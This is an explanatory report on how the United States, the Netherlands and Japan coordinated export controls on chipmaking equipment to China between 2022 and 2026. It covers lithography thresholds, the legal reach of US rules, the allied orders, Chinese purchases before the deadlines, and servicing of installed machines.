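# How the United States Coordinated Chipmaking Tool Controls with the Netherlands and Japan

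## Chipmaking tools, their makers and the limits of American export law

Between 2022 and 2024 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each restricted exports to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips. The United States acted first, in October 2022, then pressed the other two governments to follow because American licence requirements did not fully cover machines that Dutch and Japanese companies shipped from factories outside the United States. Both governments agreed to impose their own restrictions in an unpublished understanding in January 2023.

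### The machines and who makes them

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. In a fabrication plant, or fab, the wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the policy think tank IAPS. These machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

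Most layers of a chip go through the same cycle. A deposition machine lays a thin film over the wafer, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, the resist, on top. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and a developing machine washes away the parts that the pattern marks for removal. An etching machine cuts into the film where the resist is gone, usually with ionised gas. Cleaning machines remove the residue, and inspection machines measure the result before the next layer begins.

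| Step | Large American makers | Dutch and Japanese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron |
| Coating and developing | None | Tokyo Electron |
| Lithography | None | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon, Canon |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron |
| Cleaning | Lam Research | Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron, in some product lines |

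*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that five of these companies (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the market at $136.2 billion that year, of which ASML took $27.5 billion, about a fifth.

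Shares within a single chipmaking step matter more for export controls, and some are far higher. ASML has about 83 per cent of the lithography market, the House Select Committee on the CCP found, with Nikon and Canon strong mainly in machines for older chips. Tokyo Electron had 91 per cent of the market for coating and developing machines in 2025 but only 23 per cent for dry etching, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which the company itself requested. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. They lag most in lithography, where Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* counts only ASML, Canon and Nikon as makers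 of commercially viable systems.

Washington faced two different problems. It could stop Lam Research and Applied Materials from selling etching and deposition tools to a Chinese fab, but the fab could then buy from Tokyo Electron, and the main effect might be to move revenue from California to Japan. No large American company sold lithography tools, so Washington had no comparable sales to block.

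### EUV, immersion DUV and repeated exposure

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print is roughly *k* × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* is a factor that depends on the process and cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35, giving a λ / NA of about 143 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, giving about 41 nanometres. For the same *k*, EUV prints detail about three and a half times finer than immersion DUV.

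EUV light is very hard to make. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House and State Department official, describes a laser that fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. Each droplet turns to plasma and gives off EUV light, which a series of almost perfectly smooth mirrors directs to the wafer. One machine has more than 100,000 parts. Only ASML sells these machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each. According to IAPS, developing them took 17 years and €6 billion.

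An immersion DUV machine can partly make up the difference by printing the same layer more than once, which is called multi-patterning. If the machine can print lines no closer than 80 nanometres apart, the fab can print and etch one set, then print a second set shifted sideways by 40 nanometres, so that the finished layer has lines 40 nanometres apart. A fab without EUV can use this method to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation (the number is an industry label and no longer measures any one feature). If the second set lands three nanometres off, one gap shrinks to 37 nanometres and its neighbour widens to 43, and enough such errors ruin the chip. The accuracy of this alignment, called overlay, later became a threshold in the export rules.

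Each extra exposure also requires more deposition, etching and cleaning, so the method costs more and spoils more wafers. Capstone's consultancy report *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* points out that most chipmakers would find this uneconomic, but state backing lets China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), absorb the loss. Even so, McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that China still could not make 5-nanometre chips without EUV.

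Controls on chipmaking tools are hard to write because the same machine can help make both advanced and ordinary chips. ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion lithography machine, can help a fab reach 7 nanometres, but it is also useful for making 28-nanometre chips, which the controls do not cover.

### How EUV sales to China stopped

Washington had dealt with EUV before it wrote its 2022 rule, without applying American law to ASML. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* gives the fullest account. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, whom press reports identified as SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale outright, found none, and tried to persuade the Dutch instead. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, and Secretary of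 State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. At the White House on 18 July, Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology.

Dutch records show that the licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June 2019, and that the government granted no new one in the following eight weeks, the usual period for a renewal. ASML applied again and was still waiting in January 2020. That month the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, publicly confirmed the American pressure, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020), which cited a Dutch newspaper.

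In 2019 the Dutch government let one EUV export licence lapse and did not issue another. Later accounts tend to say that the Trump administration got the Dutch to "block" EUV, which is fair as to the outcome, though the step was quieter than a ban. The government never said that it had acted at American request, and told Reuters that licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion. The halt has lasted, and in 2026 TrendForce, a market research firm, still listed EUV among the exports that the Netherlands prohibits.

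This case was unusually easy because ASML was the only seller, only one machine was on order, and the sale already needed a Dutch licence, so the Dutch government could block it by withholding the licence. ASML continued to ship older machines to China and expected its sales there to grow.

### The American rule of 7 October 2022

The broader restrictions came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its rule of 7 October 2022 covered both advanced chips and the tools to make them. BIS justified the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by arguing that China was using advanced computing and AI to make military decisions faster and more accurate, to run autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its citizens.

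The rule covered tools as well as chips because a ban on selling chips does little if the buyer can make them. BIS held that Chinese production of such chips would harm American security. It also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian industry to the armed forces and makes it hard for an exporter to tell which products will end up in weapons. The rule therefore required a licence to supply advanced chipmaking even when there was no evidence of a military customer.

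On tools it did three things:

- It put a set of machines on the control list under a new entry, 3B090, and required a licence to send them anywhere in China. The entry included, for instance, deposition machines that fill tiny channels with cobalt or tungsten and leave almost no gaps.
- It required a licence for any item under the EAR, down to an ordinary pump or valve, if the exporter knew that it would help make chips at a Chinese fab that produced advanced ones.
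- It told American citizens, residents and companies that they needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even with goods that had no American content.

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's summary, "advanced" here means logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, working-memory (DRAM) chips at about 18 nanometres or below, and flash-memory (NAND) chips with 128 or more layers. BIS would normally refuse a licence, but it judged applications case by case for plants in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or a friendly country.

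The bureau expected the three tool measures together to add about 80 licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 from the controls on chips and computers.

### Three ways to reach a foreign machine

The EAR cover goods in the United States and American-made goods anywhere. They cover a machine that a Dutch or Japanese company builds at home only under special provisions. In 2022 there were three of these, two applying to goods and one to people.

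Under the **de minimis rule**, the EAR apply to a whole foreign-made machine if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, ordinarily 25 per cent for China. Suppose a Dutch machine sells for $60 million and contains $18 million of American parts, but only $12 million of those parts would need a licence if shipped to China by themselves. Only those $12 million count, so the share is 20 per cent and the rule does not bring the machine under the EAR. If the controlled parts were worth $16 million, the share would be nearly 27 per cent and the EAR would apply.

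Commerce tried to apply this rule to ASML's EUV machine during the 2018–19 campaign, but an audit found the machine's American content below the threshold, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. McGuire stresses that advanced ASML and Tokyo Electron machines depend on components that only American firms make. But the threshold is based on those components' share of the machine's price, and even an irreplaceable part can be a small fraction of the price of a $150 million machine. American spare parts shipped separately are still American goods, so ASML could not freely send them to an advanced Chinese fab.

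A **foreign direct product rule** depends instead on how the item was made. It can cover a product with no American parts if the maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce it. Nearly everyone in the industry does, so this is potentially the widest of the three. But each such rule applies only to the products, buyers or uses that Commerce specifies. The October 2022 rule created two of them, one for advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, and the other for supercomputers in China. It also widened an older rule for 28 Chinese organisations, which were mostly supercomputing centres, chip designers and AI companies and did not include SMIC.

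BIS did not write a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools until December 2024. The earlier supercomputer rule could have covered a sale if the toolmaker knew its machine would help produce parts for a Chinese supercomputer, but it did not cover a normal sale of an immersion machine to a Chinese fab.

The United States chose to leave this gap. McGuire, who worked on these policies in government, says the Biden administration could have banned any tool containing American technology, which would have covered nearly every tool in the world, but preferred narrower controls agreed with allies. Commerce could also have changed the 25 per cent figure, which it had considered lowering as early as 2019. It presumably held back because it was reluctant to override two allied governments and because it worried, as exporters did in their comments on the rule, that foreign firms that fear American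 jurisdiction may design American parts out of their products.

The **US persons control** applies to people. From 12 October 2022, an American engineer at ASML or Tokyo Electron needed a licence to install or repair a machine at an advanced Chinese fab, even if the machine was outside the EAR. This partly constrained allied companies, which employ Americans and have American subsidiaries. But it did not restrict the machine, and a Dutch or Japanese engineer could lawfully do the same job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) records one commenter's objection that no ally had put a similar duty on its own nationals.

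### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments normally settle such questions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that has met since 1996 to agree on lists of arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Chipmaking equipment has been on such lists since the Cold War. ASML's EUV machine needed a Dutch licence because of Wassenaar. In 2020 the trade journalist van Gerven noted in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* that Washington had no formal power over the sale but could appeal to the arrangement.

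The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus because it has no authority over its members. It is not a treaty, and it issues no licences. Each state writes the agreed list into its own law and decides which exports to approve, so members that opposed an entry could not be made to enforce it. Consensus also lets any member, including Russia, block a new entry. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it was unlikely to help the United States restrict China's access to technology.

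Many companies complained that Commerce should have gone to the Wassenaar Arrangement before acting alone, since controls that only one country applies send business elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied a year later that the matter was too urgent to wait and that its rules stood "pending adoption" by the group, which had still not adopted them. Washington took its case directly to the Dutch and Japanese governments, the ones that could license exports of immersion machines and Japanese etchers.

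## How the Netherlands and Japan came to adopt matching controls

### The decision to act first

The Commerce Department consulted allies about its October 2022 rule but published it alone, without waiting for the Dutch and Japanese governments to be ready to announce their own controls. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Allen and Benson (2023) call this a major diplomatic gamble. They write that the administration took the gamble because it wanted to respond quickly to rapid advances in Chinese AI and chipmaking.

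Allied toolmakers might take over the Chinese sales that American ones had to give up. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA raised this concern, according to Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions*. Many commenters on the rule made the same case to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They pointed out that Congress had stated a preference for controls that several countries apply together in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They also warned that foreign toolmakers would "design out" American parts. Some shared the rule's aims but expected it to damage American companies without stopping China.

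BIS replied in October 2023, when it revised the rule. It read the 2018 Act as allowing the United States to act alone while it sought agreement. It did not dispute that the controls led buyers to design out American items, but said it had narrowed them and that licensing officers would now consider how easily a buyer could replace an American item. It also said a temporary general licence would give toolmakers in the United States and allied countries time to find suppliers outside China and other arms-embargoed states. BIS loosened the US persons control as well, so that Americans could more easily work for companies headquartered in closely allied countries.

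By then the Dutch and Japanese lists were both in force, which answered much of the objection for the machines they covered. But American companies had worked under the restrictions for more than nine months before Japan's controls took effect and almost eleven before the Dutch ones did, and BIS gave no estimate in its reply of the sales they lost. Going first presumably helped American diplomats, who could tell the Dutch and Japanese governments that American companies had already given up the sales in question.

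### The talks and the January 2023 understanding

The White House led the final talks. National security adviser Jake Sullivan chaired the meetings with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington that ended on 27 January 2023, and President Biden had met Prime Ministers Fumio Kishida and Mark Rutte separately earlier that month, as The Diplomat (2023) reported. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written the American rule and had the technical staff. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that such negotiations require highly specialised knowledge of chip supply chains, and that BIS has since lost long-serving experts who had handled them. After January, BIS continued to work with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) through a bilateral commerce partnership, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced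 Semiconductor Export Controls*.

No government published a text of the agreement, so most of what is known about its terms comes from Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said that the two allies would extend some of the American controls to their own companies, that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion DUV machines to China, and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. They expected no public announcement and thought the legal work could take months.

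Officials confirmed much less. On the day the talks ended, White House spokesman John Kirby said they had covered "emerging technologies" but declined to say whether there was a deal on chips. Rutte told reporters in The Hague that the talks had gone on for a long time and that any result might not be very visible. The following Tuesday, Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, acknowledged that a deal existed when he told reporters, "We can't talk about the deal right now." Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, advised clients that each country would draft its own measures instead of copying the American ones. The later Dutch and Japanese rules support Bloomberg's account of the lithography terms. It remains unknown whether the three governments also agreed on licensing policy or dates.

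The Dutch cabinet had started to set out its own reasons for controls before the talks ended. On 1 December 2022 it sent parliament a framework for chip technology exports with three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Controls could help preserve that leadership or weaken it. Two days before the deal, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that China would develop the machines itself if it could not import them: "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there."

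Japan had more companies at risk. According to Chiang and Ke of the trade publication DIGITIMES, Japanese suppliers had higher market shares in China than American or Dutch ones, so tighter controls would hurt them more. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* describes both Japan and the Netherlands as trying to steer a middle course between Washington and Beijing.

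China first tried persuasion. In January 2023 its foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, urged "the relevant countries" to uphold the multilateral trade system, saying this would serve their own long-term interests. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published its regulation, Beijing announced export licensing for eight items made from gallium and six made from germanium, materials that chipmakers need. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) describes the Chinese measure as potentially related to the Dutch one, a link that the timing supports but does not prove.

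### The Dutch regulation

Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister for foreign trade, gave the first official account of the Dutch plans in a letter to parliament dated 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She wrote that the cabinet had concluded from technological and geopolitical developments that it needed further controls, and that talks with "international partners" had supported that conclusion. She named neither the United States nor China, but she did mention that Dutch machines matter in combination with advanced technologies made elsewhere, which was the practical argument for acting jointly.

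Schreinemacher promised to propose the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement but saw little chance of consensus there, so she turned to national law. The European Union keeps a common list of dual-use goods that need an export licence. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state add its own items for reasons of public security or human rights, and a Dutch decree lets the trade minister do so by ministerial order. Other member states may then apply the Dutch list to their own exporters. No government had used that provision before, and Schreinemacher doubted that many would, since few have companies that make such machines.

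The order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the government gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It forbids the export of the following without a licence, along with specially designed parts, software and technology for them:

- immersion DUV machines above a set performance, and lithography machines that use light of a shorter wavelength;
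- pellicles for EUV, the thin films that protect the mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern), and the equipment that makes them;
- machines that deposit, one atomic layer at a time, the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage;
- machines that grow crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium layers at 685 °C or below;
- machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres between metal wires with an insulating material, leaving no voids.

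The order covers a lithography machine that uses light of 193 nanometres or longer only if it meets two criteria. First, the finest detail it can print, calculated as 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture (NA), must be 45 nanometres or less. An immersion machine, which has water between lens and wafer, can reach 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A dry machine cannot have an NA above 1, so it cannot get below 48 nanometres and is not covered. Second, the machine's overlay, or how closely it aligns layers, must be within 1.50 nanometres, which excludes older immersion machines.

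In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued on the day of the minister's letter, ASML said that it had received no exact definition of "most advanced" and interpreted it as the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. It expected no material effect on its finances, partly because customers who make older kinds of chips could use less advanced machines. When the government published the order almost four months later, ASML confirmed its interpretation in a second statement, which TechPowerUp reproduced. The older immersion machines did not need a Dutch export license until 2024.

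An exporter applies to Dutch customs, naming the final destination and end user. The minister decides whether to grant the licence. She can attach conditions, and can withdraw a licence already granted if foreign or security policy requires it. The government expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that.

The order covers only exports from the EU, so ASML can move a machine from Veldhoven to a customer in Germany without a licence (Baker McKenzie, 2023). If a company then wanted to ship that machine from Germany to China, it would be up to German authorities to control the export, under either the EU's common list or a national measure. The common list did not include the machine in 2023.

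### Japan's 23 items

METI published its draft on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April. It issued the final order on 23 May, and the order came into force on 23 July, more than a month before the Dutch one. Japanese law already required licences for chipmaking equipment in general terms, so METI could add machines through a ministerial order without amending the statute or the cabinet order beneath it. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023) counts an increase from 10 categories of equipment to 33. Baker McKenzie groups the 23 new categories by type.

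| Type | Items | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that strip copper oxide and residue in a vacuum before copper deposition |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines for cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium layers |
| Annealing | 1 | Heat treatment that removes voids from thin films |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines; coating and developing machines for EUV; EUV pellicles and the equipment that makes them |
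| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut deep, narrow holes; wet etching that removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that inspect EUV masks |

Japan's list is much longer than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make machines for many more steps of chipmaking. The list also covers coating and developing, Tokyo Electron's strongest field. Japan's draft used the same formula and 45-nanometre limit for immersion lithography as the Dutch order, but it had no overlay test. As worded, it therefore covered every immersion machine, including types that ASML could still export freely.

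The licence requirement applies to every destination, but the procedure differs. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, a guide from a company that sells export-compliance software, counts 42 destinations for which exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments. They are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Japan and Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Strictly, sales to South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan require a bulk licence, although press reports at the time said they would need no licence. For about 160 other destinations, including China, exporters must normally apply for a licence for each shipment, and METI refuses if it sees a risk of military use. Nakagawa and colleagues describe one exception, a bulk licence for repeated sales to the same established customer, which was in principle available for sales to Chinese buyers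 too.

### Why neither ally named China

The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch order "country-neutral". Japanese trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura told reporters that Japan's measure was not a ban, did not target any single country and was not coordinated with the United States. An unnamed Japanese official quoted in TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports* argued that covering all regions addressed a wider range of risks, since "China is not the only risk out there".

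Nishimura's denial of coordination is hard to take literally. Graves had already acknowledged a deal with Japan, and the Dutch and Japanese lists share specific details that two ministries drafting alone would be unlikely to both choose. Both lists include a machine that deposits insulating material with a dielectric constant below 3.3, without voids, in gaps narrower than 25 nanometres. Both also calculate resolution with a factor of 0.25 and set the limit at 45 nanometres.

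Neutral wording allowed both governments to justify the controls by the risk of military use, a reason their export laws recognise, and gave Beijing less ground to complain of discrimination. It added little paperwork, since Japan eased trade with friendly countries through bulk licences and the Dutch expected few applications. But it also left each government free to decide how strictly to treat China, and neither country's published rules require it to refuse a sale there.

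### The three systems compared

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) divides export controls into those on listed items, named end users, particular end uses and services. The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 were controls on listed items. The American system combined a list with controls on end use and on people.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
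|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022; revised November 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Items | Listed machines, widened in 2023; any item under the EAR if meant for an advanced Chinese fab | A short list of lithography and deposition machines and EUV pellicle equipment | 23 types of equipment across six groups |
| Immersion lithography threshold | From November 2023: 45 nm resolution, overlay up to 2.40 nm | 45 nm resolution, overlay up to 1.50 nm | 45 nm resolution; no overlay test in the draft |
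| Destinations named | China and Macau; from November 2023 also other arms-embargoed countries | None; applies to all exports from the EU | None; simpler procedure for 42 destinations |
| Licensing policy | Normally refused for China; case by case for plants owned by American or allied companies | Case by case, against the three goals of December 2022 | Case by case for China; refused if military use is a concern |
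| End-use control on advanced chipmaking | Yes | None in the 2023 order | None; a general control covers weapons uses |
| Control on what nationals do abroad | Yes, the US persons control | None in the 2023 order | No equivalent |

The largest difference is in the end-use row. If an advanced Chinese fab needs a vacuum pump that appears on no list, an American supplier that knows where the pump is going needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. A Dutch or Japanese supplier can ship a similar pump if it is made with too little American content to fall under the EAR. The same applies to any complete machine that falls just short of an allied threshold. A list can also go out of date when a toolmaker alters a design or a fab finds a new use for an older model, whereas an end-use control still applies.

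End-use controls also have a weakness because they depend on what the exporter knows about its customer. One commenter told BIS that Chinese fabs might resell equipment, or whole production lines, to makers of military goods. BIS replied that such transfers already needed American permission and that toolmakers usually have staff on site. A list of controlled equipment avoids some of this uncertainty because the exporter must apply for a license no matter who the buyer is.

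BIS moved partway towards its allies' method in its October 2023 revision. It removed the special entry 3B090 and listed that entry's machines, along with additional types, under the older entries 3B001 and 3B002. BIS reasoned that familiar codes would make compliance and enforcement easier worldwide.

### Additions to the lists from 2024 to 2026

The Dutch government brought older immersion machines under licence in September 2024, then broadly extended its controls on 1 April 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) adds inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, machines that measure overlay to within half a nanometre, and several kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment. It also covers software that optimises mask patterns for DUV lithography, and any equipment that raises the output of a controlled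 lithography machine by 1 per cent or more. Without the control on such upgrades, a fab could add capacity despite the restrictions on new machines.

Some of these additions brought the Dutch list closer to Japan's. For example, the two cleaning entries closely match machines that Japan had controlled since July 2023, so the allies took about twenty months to align on those items.

The EU then adopted part of the Dutch list. Since 15 November 2025, its common list has included the better immersion machines, EUV pellicles and three of the deposition and crystal-growth machines from the 2023 order, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). Every EU government must now require a licence for these items, so exporters can no longer avoid the requirement by going through another member state. The older immersion machines, the cleaning and inspection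 equipment and the newer deposition entries are still controlled only under Dutch law.

Japan's additions have concerned chips and research more than production machines. In September 2024, according to METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2024), it listed imaging equipment and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the control electrode surrounds the channel. A larger package in May 2025 included mask-writing machines and machines for nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist with a mould instead of projecting it with light. A February 2026 rule deals with products that contain programmable chips.

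The Japanese change closest to the American approach took effect in October 2025. Hamamoto explains that exporters of designated integrated circuits and inspection equipment outside Japan's main list must now check the end use and end user themselves, including for sales to China. They need a licence if they find a risk of weapons use, but the rule does not treat advanced chipmaking itself as a weapons use.

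## Machines delivered before the deadlines and servicing afterwards

Under the controls, Chinese fabs could lawfully buy allied machines before the exporting country required licences for them, and could keep those machines running afterwards with the makers' help.

### The intervals between the rules

| Equipment | First American step | Allied licence requirement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition machines on the first US list | Rule of 7 October 2022 | Japan, 23 July 2023 | More than 9 months |
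| Newer immersion machines (NXT:2000i and later) | Understanding of 27 January 2023 | Netherlands, 1 September 2023 | 7 months |
| Older immersion machines | Rule in force 17 November 2023 | Netherlands, September 2024 | Almost 10 months |
| Machines that inspect wafers and measure overlay | Rule of December 2024, compliance from 31 December | Netherlands, 1 April 2025 | 3 months |

The Dutch government also licensed ASML to keep delivering its newer immersion machines until the end of 2023. Chinese customers therefore had eleven months after the January understanding, which the press reported immediately, to take delivery of machines that can run for decades. The interval for older immersion machines mattered less because, from November 2023, an American rule applied directly to their sale to advanced Chinese fabs.

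By 2025 the allies were moving faster. The Dutch control entries for inspection equipment from April 2025 use the same thresholds as the American entries from three months earlier.

### What China bought

Before the controls, Japan was by far the largest of the three suppliers to China. In 2021 it exported $11.8 billion of chipmaking equipment there, compared with $6.8 billion from the United States and $2.5 billion from the Netherlands, according to Chiang and Ke's *Japanese semiconductor equipment makers worse hit by export controls than western peers*.

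Dutch sales then grew fastest. ASML publishes China's share of its machine sales, which can be multiplied by total machine sales to estimate its sales to China in euros.

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate amount |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 20% of all sales | €8.9 billion, including servicing |

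The shares for 2024 and 2025 come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*, and the sales totals for those years from ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. China's share jumped from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026).

China's share of ASML's sales fell in 2026 mostly because other customers bought more. Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026) reported that ASML had warned its China sales would "decline significantly" that year. But demand for AI chips raised ASML's forecast for total sales to €44–45 billion by October, according to the financial site 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). China's share, a fifth of that, would be about as much as China spent on ASML machines in 2024.

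Customs data show the rush before the Dutch deadline more directly. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that China's imports of chipmaking machines had risen 14 per cent in 2023, to almost $40 billion, while its total imports fell. In December, the last month of licensed deliveries, imports of lithography machines from the Netherlands were nearly 1,000 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Japan's figures follow a different pattern. China took 39 per cent of Japan's equipment exports in 2021 and about half in the first quarter of 2024, according to Reuters. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from 26 per cent in 2021 to about 44 per cent in the year to March 2024 and about half in the following quarter, then fell to just under 40 per cent by mid-2025. That peak came almost a year after Japan's controls took effect, so a rush to beat the deadline cannot explain most of it. Chinese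 fabs must have been buying mainly equipment that Japan did not list or was willing to license.

### The licence withdrawn at the end of 2023

Washington tried to shorten the period before the Dutch deadline, when ASML could still ship machines to China. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) dates the revocation to late 2023, only weeks before the licences were due to expire.

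Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to cancel deliveries already scheduled. Its unnamed sources said that national security adviser Jake Sullivan had called the Dutch government about the deliveries, and that Dutch officials suggested the Americans speak to ASML directly. The licence revocation came after most of the year's deliveries, and ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results, which suggests that the revocation stopped few machines. An end date for deliveries under existing contracts would have been easier to settle in January 2023, before ASML had licences and its customers had delivery dates.

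### What the sales figures leave out

None of these totals measures how much advanced capacity China gained. They include machines for 28-nanometre and older chips, which the controls deliberately did not restrict, and machines for plants in China owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies. ASML also attributed part of the 2023 surge to its backlog. It said it had been able to fill less than half of its Chinese orders in the previous two years, and that when other customers postponed deliveries, it sent the machines to China.

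Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of machines. ASML's sales of DUV machines worldwide fell from 374 in 2024 to 279 in 2025, while its income from immersion machines rose. Judging how much harm the delay did would require knowing how many machines of each model went to each fab, and no government has published those figures. The December 2023 spike is the best evidence of stockpiling, because it coincided with a deadline that applied only to the newer immersion machines.

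### What an installed machine needs

An immersion machine has to align each pattern with the last one to within a nanometre or two, thousands of times a day. According to ASML, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have huge implications at this level of accuracy. Over time, the machine's laser weakens, its moving parts wear and its optics drift. Engineers therefore service it throughout its life by replacing parts, recalibrating it and updating its software.

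Without servicing, a fab loses output because repairs take longer and machines are poorly calibrated. Suppose that lithography limits production and that the machines run 90 per cent of the time. If slower repairs reduce that to 72 per cent, the fab processes a fifth fewer wafers. Suppose also that each chip needs 30 critical alignments, each of which succeeds 99 per cent of the time. About 74 per cent of chips survive all 30. If poor calibration lowers the success rate to 98 per cent, only 55 per cent survive. Together the two changes cut the output of good chips by about two-fifths. A fab making older chips with five such alignments would lose about a quarter. These numbers are invented, but they show why Washington saw servicing as a way to limit advanced production in particular, because multi-patterning adds alignments.

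Servicing is also a substantial business. China accounted for 36 per cent of ASML's total revenue in 2024 and 41 per cent of its machine sales, which implies that Chinese customers spent around €1.2 billion on servicing and upgrades that year.

### Which law covers the work

| What an advanced Chinese fab needs | American law | Dutch or Japanese law |
|---|---|---|
| An American engineer sent by an American toolmaker | Licence required, since the company is itself a US person | Not applicable |
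| An American engineer sent by ASML or Tokyo Electron | Licence required from October 2022; exempt since 17 November 2023 | The 2023 orders do not restrict the engineer's labour |
| A Dutch or Japanese engineer | No control on the person | The same |
| An American-made spare part | Licence required | Not needed if shipped from the United States |
| A spare part made by ASML | Covered only if a special provision applies | Dutch licence if specially designed for a listed machine |
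| A software update | Licence required if the software is under the EAR | Dutch licence if specially designed for a listed machine |

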